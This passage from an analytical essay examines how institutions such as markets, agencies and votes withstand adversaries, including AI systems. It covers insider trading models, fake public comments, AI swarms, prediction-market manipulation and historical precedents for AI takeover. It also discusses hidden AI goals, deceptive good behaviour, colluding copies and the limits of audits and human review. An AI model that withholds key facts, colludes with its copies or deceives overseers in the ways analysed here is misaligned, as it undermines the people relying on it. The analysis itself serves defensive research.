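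Epoch AI expected developers to replace such scripts by training models, through trial and error, to decide when to start more copies, how to divide a task and how to avoid interfering with one another. Training had earlier made it unnecessary to tell models to think step by step. Epoch AI believes that most economically important tasks can be split into parts that need little shared context, but calls the exact share an open problem.

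Training that rewards copies for the group's result could correct some of the failures described above. The copies might learn to report facts that only one of them has, to leave a simple job to one agent, and to keep trying different approaches after another copy has found a good one. It would also push them towards a common aim. It would improve their pooled judgement less, because copies that share a false belief can communicate perfectly and still all be wrong.

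## What happens to pooled judgement when one participant is an adversary

Averages and votes cancel out honest mistakes because the people making those mistakes aren't all trying to push the result in one direction. But a participant who cares more about the result than the truth can choose an answer for its effect on the total.

The three officials described earlier estimated a project's cost at 80, 100 and 150 million, an average of 110 million. If a fourth official, who wants the project cancelled, says 1,000 million, the mean jumps to 332.5 million, and a bigger lie would raise it further, without limit. The median rises only from 100 to 125 million, and no lie by the fourth official can raise it beyond that. As long as more than half the participants are honest, the median lies between the lowest and highest honest estimates.

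A sensible rule for combining answers can therefore contain one crude liar with almost no drawback. But an adversary can do more damage by withholding valuable knowledge, pretending to be many people, paying to move a price, or turning the honest members against one another.

### Knowledge that one trader keeps back

Market prices pool knowledge because people who know something trade on it. But their knowledge earns money only until the price reflects it, so they have a reason to reveal it slowly. In *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, Kyle (1985) worked out how much a lone insider reveals.

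The simplest version of the model has a single round of trading in one asset. The insider knows what the asset is worth. Noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. Market makers see only the sum of all the orders, so they can't separate the insider's order from the noise traders' orders. They set the price at their best estimate of the asset's value given that sum.

Suppose the market makers expect the asset to be worth $100, with a standard deviation of $10, and the noise traders' combined order averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. In equilibrium, each share of net buying raises the price by half a cent, and the insider buys 100 shares for every dollar by which the asset is underpriced. If the asset is really worth $110, the insider buys 1,000 shares, which raises the price to $105 on average and leaves a profit of $5 a share, or $5,000.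 Buying 500 shares would earn $7.50 a share and buying 1,500 would earn $2.50, for a total of only $3,750 in either case.

Averaged over all the values the asset might have, the insider's profit is:

expected profit = value spread × noise-trade spread ÷ 2 = 10 × 1,000 ÷ 2 = $5,000

The price reveals exactly half of what the insider knows. The insider's order has a standard deviation of 100 × 10, or 1,000 shares, the same as the noise, so each contributes half the variance in the total order. Seeing the total therefore halves the market makers' uncertainty about the asset's value, reducing its variance from 100 to 50.

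Competition among informed traders reveals much more of their information. *Noise and Competition in Strategic Oligopoly* (Dridi and Germain, 2000) gives the formulas for n traders who all know the exact value and each pursue their own profit. The price reveals n/(n + 1) of the variance, and the traders' joint profit is the product of the two spreads multiplied by √n/(n + 1).

| Informed traders | Share of variance revealed | Joint profit | Profit each |
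|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 2 | 67% | $4,714 | $2,357 |
| 9 rivals | 90% | $3,000 | $333 |
| 9 copies acting as one | 50% | $5,000 | $556 |

Rival insiders reveal more of what they know because each one ignores how a larger order reduces the others' profits. Nine copies of an AI that share an aim would take that loss into account, so they would place the same total order as a single insider. The price would reveal only half of what they know, whether there were nine copies or a million.

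People find such restraint hard to keep up. If nine human traders agreed to act as one and the asset was worth $110, each would buy 111 shares and make $556. A trader who secretly bought 556 shares instead would make about $1,543 and cut the others' profits to $309 each. Copies that care only about their joint profit have nothing to gain by cheating. In this setting, a shared aim is worth $2,000 to them, and everyone else loses most of the accuracy that competition would have brought.

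The 90% figure depends on all nine rivals knowing the asset's exact value. In Dridi and Germain's more general formula, rivals can have independent, imperfect information. If the variance of each rival's error is three times the variance of the asset's value, nine rivals reveal only 56% and jointly make $3,750. So an institution that hopes to expose a well-informed adversary through competition needs rivals who are also well informed.

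When the insider in Kyle's model can trade repeatedly, the price gradually comes to reflect what the insider knows, and with continuous trading it reflects all of it by the end. *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) found that competing insiders with the same knowledge reveal most of it very rapidly. So in these models a lone insider can delay the price's correction but can't prevent it. A delay may be enough for an adversary that needs the price to look normal only until it acts.

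#### Programs that learn not to compete

Separately owned AI traders might also trade cautiously. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market based on Kyle's model in which the insiders were programs that learned by trial and error. Each program sought only its own profit and could not communicate with the others. The programs still learned to trade more cautiously than they would have if they were competing, which raised their profits and made prices less informative.

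In markets with little noise, the programs used the previous price to monitor one another. If the price had moved further than cautious trading could explain, they all traded aggressively for the next period or two, which made it unprofitable for any one program to abandon cautious trading. With two programs, profits rose about three-quarters of the way from the competitive level to that of a perfect cartel. When Dou and colleagues removed the previous price from the programs' memory, the extra profit disappeared.

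In noisy markets, a flaw in learning had a similar effect. A program that lost heavily on a bold trade through bad luck stopped making bold trades, so it never learned that they would have been profitable. A program that won by luck kept making the same trade until later results corrected its estimate. Over time, all the programs came to trade too cautiously, and they profited from one another's caution.

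These programs were much simpler than a language model and needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds of trading to settle, so they are only indirect evidence about real markets. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and the programs had none. That is a fair objection to the word and may matter in competition cases, where courts look for communication or shared intent, but it makes no difference to anyone who relies on the price.

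#### Rivals and names

An institution can respond by finding someone else with the same knowledge and a different aim. In the table, one such rival raises the share revealed from a half to two-thirds. The institution can also remove the adversary's camouflage. If Kyle's market makers could see the insider's order separately, they could work out the asset's exact value from it, and the insider would make no profit. Rules that make traders disclose who owns each account bring a market closer to this, and would also help expose many copies trading for one owner.

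Withholding information is even easier outside markets. Suppose an agency relies on an AI that has read all its files, while no official has read more than a few. The AI could answer every question truthfully and never mention the one document that matters. The students in the hidden-profile experiments overlooked decisive facts even though nobody was trying to hide them. A second AI from another developer, reading the same files, could reveal what the first withheld, as a rival trader would in a market, provided the two didn't tend to withhold the same things.

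### Millions of invented voices

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing down websites. It received more than 22 million comments. An investigation by New York's attorney general, Letitia James, later found that about 18 million were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

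The fakes came from both sides. The largest broadband companies funded a campaign that produced about 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal. They hired marketing firms to collect support from the public. One firm, Fluent, was responsible for about 4.8 million fraudulent comments, according to the attorney general's press release, reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2021). The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports that a single college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million comments opposing repeal.

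Law&Crime notes that James did not find that the broadband companies had broken New York law. The fraud also went beyond the FCC. Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments* says three of the marketing firms had worked on more than 100 other campaigns, producing another million fake comments and over 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions. James published her findings in May 2021, more than three years after the FCC voted for repeal.

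An adversary who can invent participants could reverse the result of a vote. The majority of Condorcet's 1,001 voters, each right 55% of the time, is almost never wrong. If an adversary adds 100 fake votes for the wrong answer, the majority is right only about half the time. With 200 fake votes, it is right less than 0.1% of the time. Each real voter adds so little to the expected lead that all 1,001 together favour the right answer by only about 100 votes on average, so a modest number of fakes can cancel that lead.

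Agencies, however, are supposed to judge comments by their arguments, not their number, so a million copies of one argument should carry no more weight than one. The fakes therefore didn't necessarily affect the FCC's decision, but they could still waste its time. At one minute each, 22 million comments would take one official about 200 working years to read. Software can avoid most of this work by grouping identical letters. Farrell and Schneier point out in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* that investigators detected this scheme because it was relatively crude, whereas AI can produce large numbers of comments that seem genuine.

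#### AI swarms

*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder et al., *Science*, January 2026) describes a more capable version of the same attack. A swarm is a large set of AI-run accounts, each with a lasting identity and memory. The accounts join online communities, watch how people react, test which messages work and coordinate without a person directing each step. The goal is to make an opinion look widespread so that real people adopt it.

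Schroeder and colleagues worry most about the loss of independence. People reasonably take agreement among strangers as evidence, because strangers seldom make the same mistake for the same reason. A swarm exploits this. Accounts that repeat one operator's message have a correlation of 1, so the effective number of judges among them is one, but a reader who doesn't know that they share an operator will count them separately. The article is mostly a forecast and doesn't measure how many opinions such swarms have changed.

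#### Checking who is speaking

James recommended technical safeguards against automated bulk submissions and wanted agencies to hold advocacy groups and their vendors accountable for comments they submit on others' behalf. Schroeder and colleagues suggest looking for statistical signs of coordination and giving people better ways to prove they are human.

An agency could detect fake comments by asking a small random sample of commenters whether they wrote the comments submitted in their names. If 5% of all the comments are fake, a sample of 100 has less than a 1% chance of containing none of them. Over 80% of the FCC's comments were fake, so a handful of telephone calls would have exposed the problem. The check works best when the fakes use the names of real people, who can deny having written them. An AI could answer on behalf of people it had invented, so the agency would have to use a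 channel that the AI doesn't control, such as a meeting in person.

Alternatively, the institution can choose the participants. A court draws jurors at random from an official register, so an adversary gains nothing by inventing volunteers. Random selection suits questions on which ordinary people can form a view after hearing the evidence. It works badly for tips about fraud, because the few people who know about a fraud have to volunteer what they know. They may also want to stay anonymous, and strict identity checks would put some of them off.

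### Paying to move a price

Fake accounts cost almost nothing to create, but moving the price in a prediction market, where people bet on future events, takes money. A trader who pushes the price away from the truth should lose that money. Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009) that an attempt to distort the price can even make it more accurate.

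In Kyle's model, if other traders can't predict which way a manipulator wants to push the price, the manipulator's orders look to them like more noise. With a fixed number of informed traders, the extra noise doesn't change the accuracy of the price, because those traders trade more to match it. But it raises their profits, which encourages more people to become informed.

Suppose learning the asset's value costs $4,000. With a noise spread of 1,000 shares, one informed trader makes $5,000, which covers the cost. Two would make only $2,357 each, so a second person doesn't do the research. Now a manipulator's orders double the noise spread to 2,000 shares. Two informed traders would make $4,714 each, so a second person does the research, while a third would still lose money. The price now reveals two-thirds of the variance in the asset's value instead of half. Three-quarters of what the informed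 traders make comes from the manipulator.

If traders know which way the manipulator is pushing, they can discount it. But the argument that manipulation improves accuracy holds only if some traders can discover the truth, have the money to bet on it and expect enough profit to bother. It also helps if the manipulator isn't the best-informed trader in the market, but a very capable AI might be.

#### A field test

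Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi tested how well such corrections work in *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025). They made trades that pushed prices up or down at random in 817 markets on Manifold, a website where people bet play money, then recorded the prices hourly. Because the pushes were random, any lasting price difference between the markets they pushed up and those they pushed down must have come from the trades.

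Other traders only partly corrected the prices, and the effects were still visible 60 days later. Markets were harder to manipulate if they had more traders and higher trading volume, or if people could look up a probability for the question elsewhere.

The experiment doesn't refute Hanson and Oprea, because their argument depends on traders being rewarded for checking a price, and play money gives people little reason to spend hours doing that. It does show that corrections don't happen by themselves. An agency that sets up a market on an obscure question, such as whether a certain supplier will deliver on time, will probably get few traders and low stakes, which is closer to the experiment than to the theory. People who act on the price in the meantime, like Hayek's cannery, will make mistakes even if the price later recovers.

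#### When the price decides what happens

Manipulation is cheapest when the institution bases its decision on the price. An agency might run two markets, one on unemployment if it adopts a policy and one on unemployment if it doesn't. These conditional markets usually cancel bets on the option the agency rejects and return the money. An adversary who makes a good policy look bad can therefore get its money back if the agency drops the policy. Nobody then learns what the policy would have done, so no trader can profit by correcting the price.

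The agency has some defences. It can pay into the market to attract informed traders, and it can compare the price with independent forecasts. It can also act on a 30-day average price, so that a one-day push has only a thirtieth of the effect. To encourage honest bets in conditional markets, it could promise to choose policies at random in a small share of cases, so that every bet has some chance of counting. But it would then occasionally have to adopt a policy that looks bad, which few governments would accept for anything important.

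### Setting members against each other

An adversary might also divide the institution's members without interfering with its methods. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) discusses historical examples. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque seized major ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, a small and distant kingdom.

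Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region quickly with only moderately better technology and strategy. It can do so even if it starts with little knowledge of the region and its members are divided. Cortés, for example, had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him. Kokotajlo inferred that an AI might be able to take over without first matching the rest of the world's resources, and so might skip step 4 of the five-step argument.

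Historians and Kokotajlo's own readers have raised several objections to this reading of the conquests, including the role of disease. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed many of its defenders, including the new emperor. An epidemic had probably also killed Atahualpa's father, and the succession led to a civil war that had only just ended when Pizarro arrived. After readers pressed this point, Kokotajlo added that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption. Disease doesn't explain Albuquerque's victories, since the peoples around the Indian Ocean had long been exposed to the same infections as the Portuguese.

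Steel swords, armour and horses also allowed small groups of Spaniards to survive battles against far larger armies. An AI would need some comparable advantage, and better strategy alone might not be enough. AI-assisted cyberattacks could provide that advantage, but defenders can use the same tools, whereas the Aztecs could not quickly produce steel or horses.

The objection about local allies is the most relevant to institutions. The Tlaxcalans, who had fought the Aztecs for decades, and other indigenous peoples supplied tens of thousands of the warriors who besieged the Aztec capital, alongside at most about a thousand Spaniards. On this view, 500 men joined one side of an existing conflict and ended up in power, rather than conquering an empire on their own. This weakens the claim that a small group can beat a large one by itself, but it supports the narrower claim that an outsider can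 use a society's divisions to direct far more power than it brings.

#### How an outsider profits from a split

This can happen without any deception. For example, three departments share a budget of 90 million equally and decide by majority vote. A contractor with no vote offers two of them 40 million each if they support a plan that gives the contractor 10 million and the third department nothing. Each of the two gains 10 million, so the plan passes. The group could easily have refused, but the contractor got its money by dealing with the members separately and making two of them better off.

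The third department could counter, for instance, by offering to split the whole 90 million with one of the others. In principle this bargaining could go on forever, because for every division of the money some majority prefers a different one. An adversary that can draft and deliver offers faster than the departments can meet has a good chance of holding the winning coalition when the vote is held.

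Institutions can protect themselves by agreeing in advance that nobody will negotiate alone, making members disclose the offers they receive, and requiring unanimity to change the basic rules. Disclosure creates the common knowledge that Weyl considers essential, since each member then knows what the others have heard. But it doesn't remove the grievances that make separate offers attractive. Nobody needed to trick the Tlaxcalans into changing sides, because they had good reasons to hate the Aztecs and won privileges under Spanish rule.

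The conquests are also a biased sample, because people remember the expeditions that succeeded. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into the interior of Florida, and only four survived. Even Cortés lost hundreds of soldiers when the Aztecs drove him out of their capital in 1520. The examples show that such takeovers are possible, but they are weak evidence of how likely one is.

### When rules make up for weaker minds

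Experiments with AI models are a more controlled way to test whether good rules can compensate for a lack of ability. In *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, Han (2026) compared groups of small Llama models, with 8 billion weights each and strict rules for handling evidence, with a 70-billion-weight Llama model that had no such rules but could make the same number of attempts. Both models are weak by current standards, so the comparison is more informative than their scores.

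One task had 12 possible answers and 16 clue cards. Each card ruled out some answers, for example both K and E, and no single card was enough to find the right one. In the group with rules, four small models each received four different cards and copied them into a standard form. A program checked every entry against the original card and put the correct ones into a shared table, and a final model used the table to choose the answer. This group beat the large model by 58 percentage points (95% confidence interval 44 to 72).

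The rules worked by bringing all the clues together. When three models had only two cards each, the group was right 26% of the time. With four cards each, including some duplicates, it was right 96% of the time, and with all 16 cards in the table it was always right. A more intelligent model could reason better about the cards it saw but could not deduce what was on the others.

The other task is closer to an attack by fake participants. Several reports repeated the same prominent but wrong clue. Voting, repeated attempts and free discussion all failed to correct the mistake because they counted the repetitions as separate evidence. The small models, whose rules required each claim to match a record, beat the large model by 68 points (95% confidence interval 55 to 81).

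What the check examined mattered more than whether there was one. In a further test, Han inserted one false report in exactly the right format. A rule that examined only the format accepted the report, while one that compared it with the original record caught it, and accuracy was 50 points higher.

#### Audits that can't detect lies

Han studied deception in a separate simulation. Some reporters had an aim of their own and could report whatever suited it instead of what they had seen. Without audits, the group was right 26.5% of the time. Auditing 10% of the reports raised this to 53.5%, which was a bigger improvement than making the reporters' own information much more accurate. But when an audit couldn't tell a true report from a false one, the gain was zero, however severe the penalty.

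The reason is a matter of simple arithmetic. A reporter who cares only about the payoff will be deterred from lying if:

gain from the lie < chance of an audit × chance that the audit detects the lie × penalty

If a lie is worth 10 to the liar and the agency audits one report in ten, a penalty of more than 100 is enough to deter lying when audits detect every lie. If audits detect half the lies, the penalty has to exceed 200. If they detect none, the expected penalty is zero, so no penalty is large enough to deter lying.

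Checking work can also take much less ability than doing it. Comparing an entry with a card requires only reading, and confirming Madoff's trades would have required one enquiry to the clearing house. A weaker institution can therefore resist a cleverer adversary when the adversary's claims leave a record that the adversary doesn't control. The institution loses this advantage when the adversary can alter the record, or when the claim is a strategic judgement that nobody can test for years. Checking also doesn't help against an insider who says nothing, because there is no statement to compare with the facts.

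Han's evidence on deception is limited to simulated agents, because the real language models he tried reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions. Stronger models also needed the rules less. In three other tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no better with valid rules than with broken ones, because it could sort out the evidence by itself. DeepSeek V3.2 still gained a lot from valid rules, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain was in between. An institution with very able members may therefore need fewer rules for organising evidence, but it will still depend on those members passing on the facts they hold.

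A fast adversary can also overwhelm a good check. Suppose an agency has the staff to audit 1,000 reports a year and receives 10,000, so it audits one in ten. If an AI submits enough reports to bring the total to a million, the agency can audit only one in a thousand, and the penalty needed to deter a lie worth 10 rises from 100 to 10,000. The agency could keep the audit rate up by charging a deposit for each report or automating the simplest comparisons. The penalty must also fall on the AI's operator, because a fine doesn't deter a copy of the AI that the operator can delete and replace.

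## Institutions that run the same AI themselves

A tax authority can rent the same AI models as a fraudster and run thousands of copies. The contest is then between people using AI and an AI working alone. This is the main reply to the five-step argument, because better models would help both sides.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a well-known version of the reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who are using AI. They think the property that matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans have far more power than their distant ancestors, despite having much the same biology, because they have better tools and knowledge.

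They accept that chess is an exception, since a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than play its moves, but they expect few important tasks to be like chess. Where superhuman speed is essential, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can automate the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole system. They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits how well anyone can do and people are already near that limit.

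The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, disagrees. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, accepts that there is a limit but argues that there is no reason to put it at the human level. In 1980, professional pundits would have seemed to be the best forecasters, but superforecasters later did better. In the Metaculus results, bots have caught up with a team of professionals. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction but doesn't settle the matter, because the bots started well behind and it would be a coincidence if they stopped improving at exactly this point.

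People using an AI can do worse than the AI alone, even though they could always adopt its answer, because they don't always know when they should. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases, and a reviewer corrects half of its mistakes but overturns 3% of its correct answers. Accuracy rises to 92.3%. If the AI improves to 99%, the same reviewer lowers accuracy to 96.5%, because the AI now makes so few mistakes that the reviewer overturns more correct answers than they fix wrong ones.

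The reactor is also an easier case than an adversary, because it doesn't search for weaknesses in its controls. In practice, to withstand an adversary, an institution with AI needs enough computing power and models about as good as the adversary's. It also has to adopt those models in time and be able to trust them, and its people have to act on the results.

### Enough computing power

A government and the companies that obey its laws control far more hardware than a criminal gang or an AI that has to steal or rent its computing power. Their advantage is less certain against a leading AI developer, or a system running in that developer's data centres, because a few developers hold a large share of the world's AI computing power.

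A single agency has much less. The hypothetical agency of 5,000 people faced an adversary with 97 times as many working hours. Suppose it now spends an extra tenth of its wage bill, or $45 million to $90 million a year, on AI. At Epoch AI's estimate of $1 to $10 for an hour's worth of human work, this buys 4.5 million to 90 million hours. With its staff's 9 million hours, the agency has 13.5 million to 99 million in total. The adversary has 876 million, which is still 9 to 65 times as many. However, the adversary has to spend at least about ten times as much on AI as the agency, so the gap mostly reflects the difference in their budgets.

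Defenders also have to spread their copies more thinly. If they have ten times as many copies as the adversary but divide them evenly among a hundred agencies, an adversary that concentrates on one agency outnumbers that agency's copies ten to one. Sharing work can make up for this, because one team that repairs a widely used program protects every agency that installs the repair. Tax investigators can share less of their work, because someone has to examine the facts of each case.

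### Models about as good as the adversary's

In a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the most advanced systems, partly because anyone can download and run open-weight models. They conclude that restricting access to AI gains little time. The short gap also means an institution can obtain a nearly current model.

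Many of an agency's adversaries will have worse AI than it does. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found attackers combining hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. An agency with a good commercial model should be at least as well equipped.

Institutions can't run the same AI as the adversary when the adversary is a system that its developer hasn't released. According to Genewein and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year. At that rate, a six-month-old model would need about 1.7 times as much computing as a new one to get the same result, and a two-year-old model would need about nine times as much.

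An agency can make up for a slightly weaker model by running more copies, but that may not help if the older model can't do the task at all. On 1 December 2026, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risks after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A defender whose model is one generation old may therefore miss what a newer model can find.

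### Adopting AI in time

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect organisations to adopt AI over decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. Organisations adopt AI even more slowly where mistakes can have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behaviour, including criminal risk assessment, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

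Slow adoption makes sudden mass unemployment less likely, but it also weakens defence, because public agencies are among the slowest adopters. In their later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers can skip slow organisational change, and they base their case on defenders' other advantages, such as deeper access to the systems they protect.

The AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of AI adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. These people could use AI without waiting for their employers to redesign anything. But an official using a chatbot to check a letter doesn't give the agency a system for examining every tax return.

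*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, similarly distinguishes helping individual employees from automating an institution's processes. Vaintrob found that the US government was falling behind on AI. Private employers' job listings were four times as likely as public ones to be AI-related. The Defense Department accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts, depending on whether they were measured by value or number, which left little for the civilian agencies that regulate firms and collect taxes.

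Vaintrob blames scarce technical staff, complicated procurement, old computer systems and undigitised records. Officials also have little to gain from trying something new and may be blamed if it fails.

Vaintrob expects the gap to widen, because firms that adopt AI early earn money and experience that help them adopt the next version. She adds that if AI progress accelerates, even a fixed delay will leave the government further and further behind. With steady exponential progress, though, a fixed delay would be a serious but constant handicap. An agency that is always two years behind would always need nine times as much computing as a leader. Vaintrob also says the gap might close if AI progress stalls or adoption becomes a national priority.

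Newer figures show rapid growth from a low base. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that 41 US agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. Clearer reporting rules probably account for some of the increase. Nearly 60% of the projects whose stage was known were still pilots or not yet in use. The 11 small agencies that took part had only 60 uses between them.

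Agencies have also been hiring fewer specialists. In 2024, the government posted 318 technical job listings that mentioned AI skills. Between the start of 2025 and Brookings' report in April 2026, it posted only 160 for full-time roles requiring AI expertise. Job cuts in early 2025 may have removed many recent recruits, because employees are easier to dismiss during probation.

Budgeting also adds delay, because US agencies start planning their budgets a year and a half before the financial year begins. At Genewein and colleagues' rate, the computing needed for a given result falls by about four-fifths in that time. Agencies can reduce this problem with contracts that let them switch models, but they still have to guess how much AI they will want.

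Adopting AI late and in a hurry could be worse than adopting it slowly. Vaintrob warns that after a crisis, agencies might skip testing and accept whatever terms a supplier offers. Agencies already struggle with safeguards even without that pressure. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact AI uses in operation lacked some of the required information on risk management.

### Trusting copies of the adversary's model

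An agency that buys the most capable model on the market may end up with the same model as its adversary. Its copies would then tend to overlook the same things. Suppose a model misses 10% of forged invoices and the agency adds a second check. If the two checks miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the forgeries, and their misses have a correlation of r, the share that passes both is:

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

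The table uses the correlations measured for AI judges, and assumes a correlation of 0.1 between a person and a model.

| Second check | Forgeries that pass both |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Model from the same family, misses 10% | 5.8% |
| Model from another family, misses 10% | 4.5% |
| Person who misses 30% | 4.4% |
| Fully independent check, misses 10% | 1% |

A person who misses three times as many forgeries as another model is about as useful a second check, because the person makes different mistakes.

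A deliberate adversary makes the first two models even less useful. If the adversary has the same model as the agency, it can test each invoice on its own copy and submit only those that pass. The agency's copy would then miss nearly all of them, whatever its average accuracy. A check by a different model, or by a person, is harder to test against in advance.

The agency's copies might also share the adversary's goals. This is unlikely if the adversary is a criminal who has told a model to forge invoices, since the agency has given its copies the opposite task. The danger is greater if the model has learned a goal for some outcome in the world that it pursues whatever task it receives, because the agency's own copies could then act against the agency. Copies whose only goal is to complete their assigned tasks would be safer to use.

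Narayanan and Kapoor answer that organisations give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. This practice should catch a system that misunderstands its instructions, but it may miss one that behaves well until it has something to gain from misbehaving. They regard such deception as an engineering problem, and note that defenders can examine a model's internal workings and use AI to help detect it.

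The AI Futures Project compares the problem to espionage. The CIA has to worry that an employee might be a Russian spy, however good its computer security is. The group agrees that outside controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, but thinks they will fail against much more capable systems. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how capable AI will become and whether methods of inspecting it will improve as quickly.

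A supplier could also be the source of the problem. Vaintrob warns that officials may unknowingly rely on AI subtly shaped to serve a particular agenda. Contractors helped develop 72% of the fully operational federal AI uses for which Brookings had this information, so an agency may need outside help even to understand the AI it runs. Buying from two developers makes it less likely that one hidden aim affects every system, but the second-best model may be noticeably weaker.

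Human reviewers have different aims from the AI and make different mistakes, but they are slow. Suppose an agency's AI works a hundred times as fast as a person, and reviewing its work takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do the whole task. By Amdahl's law, the agency works only about nine times as fast as before, while an adversary that skips the review works a hundred times as fast. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if people have to approve every decision, they will either approve without checking or lose out to a less careful competitor. Audits and appeals don't fully solve this because, as Rost argues, such checks weaken together when people can no longer judge the work.

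### Acting on what the AI finds

Software security is the best-measured example of a contest in which both sides have AI. Programs that search for flaws automatically have outperformed unaided people for years. Kapoor and Narayanan note that these programs were freely available to attackers, yet became core tools for defenders, who could test their own systems thoroughly. But for a time earlier in the internet's history, a 15-year-old could take down some of the largest websites.

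AI greatly increased the number of known security flaws in 2026. At the start of November, Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month (*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin, 2026). Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

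Attackers exploited about 1.4% of the recorded flaws, much the same share as before. Because twice as many flaws were recorded, the number exploited would have risen from under 700 to over 1,400. Officials nevertheless said in early November that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with discoveries. They may have been counting attacks rather than flaws, or the increase may have come later.

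On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. According to Martin, the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, but AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) adds that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the centre had seen. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that familiar defences can work against AI. But many schools, hospitals and small agencies lack those defences, and the evidence comes mostly from attackers using ordinary tools.

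#### Why repairs fall behind

Defenders have found flaws much faster than they have repaired them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its AI has found in other people's software. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Infosecurity Magazine reports VulnCheck's count of 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers. That is about 22 outstanding reports for every repair. Some of those flaws may be minor, and maintainers may have fixed others without the ledger showing it, but the gap is probably too large for unrecorded fixes to explain all of it.

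More copies of the AI can search more code at once, but a repair still depends on several people. A maintainer, often a volunteer, has to confirm the flaw and fix it without breaking anything else. Every organisation that uses the program then has to install the new version, and until it does, an attacker can still find the flaw in its copy.

Suppose an agency's technicians receive 100 reports of flaws a month and repair them all. With AI, they receive 1,000 and can repair 200. The backlog grows by 800 a month and reaches 9,600 after a year. If the technicians take reports in order, one that arrives then will wait four years.

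The technicians would do much better to start with the most dangerous flaws. If attackers exploit 1.4% of flaws, only 14 of each month's 1,000 reports describe flaws that attackers will use. An AI that picked out 150 reports containing 12 of those 14 would leave the technicians with time to spare. But it would still miss two dangerous flaws a month, and an adversary might choose flaws that defenders consider unimportant.

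The attacker also needs only one success. If an agency has 50 systems exposed to the internet and each has an independent 99% chance of being secure, there is a 39% chance that at least one is insecure. Raising each system's chance of being secure to 99.9% reduces that figure to 5%. KBY Technologies reports that after the AI Security Institute's test, the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems and install security fixes within hours. Both measures reduce the chance that at least one system is insecure, and exposing fewer systems doesn't require any AI.

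*One does not simply defend agentically* (NCSC, 2026) cautions that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that defenders' mistakes have worse consequences. An attacker whose program fails can try again, but an automatic repair that goes wrong could shut down a hospital's computers. Defenders therefore have to test repairs before installing them, a delay that attackers don't face.

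#### The same bottleneck in other agencies

A tax authority could face a similar problem. Its AI might flag 50,000 suspicious returns in a day, but investigators would still have to gather evidence, hear the taxpayers' explanations and defend their decisions in court. An AI that produces more warnings than anyone can investigate fails Herbert Simon's test, because it demands more of the organisation's attention.

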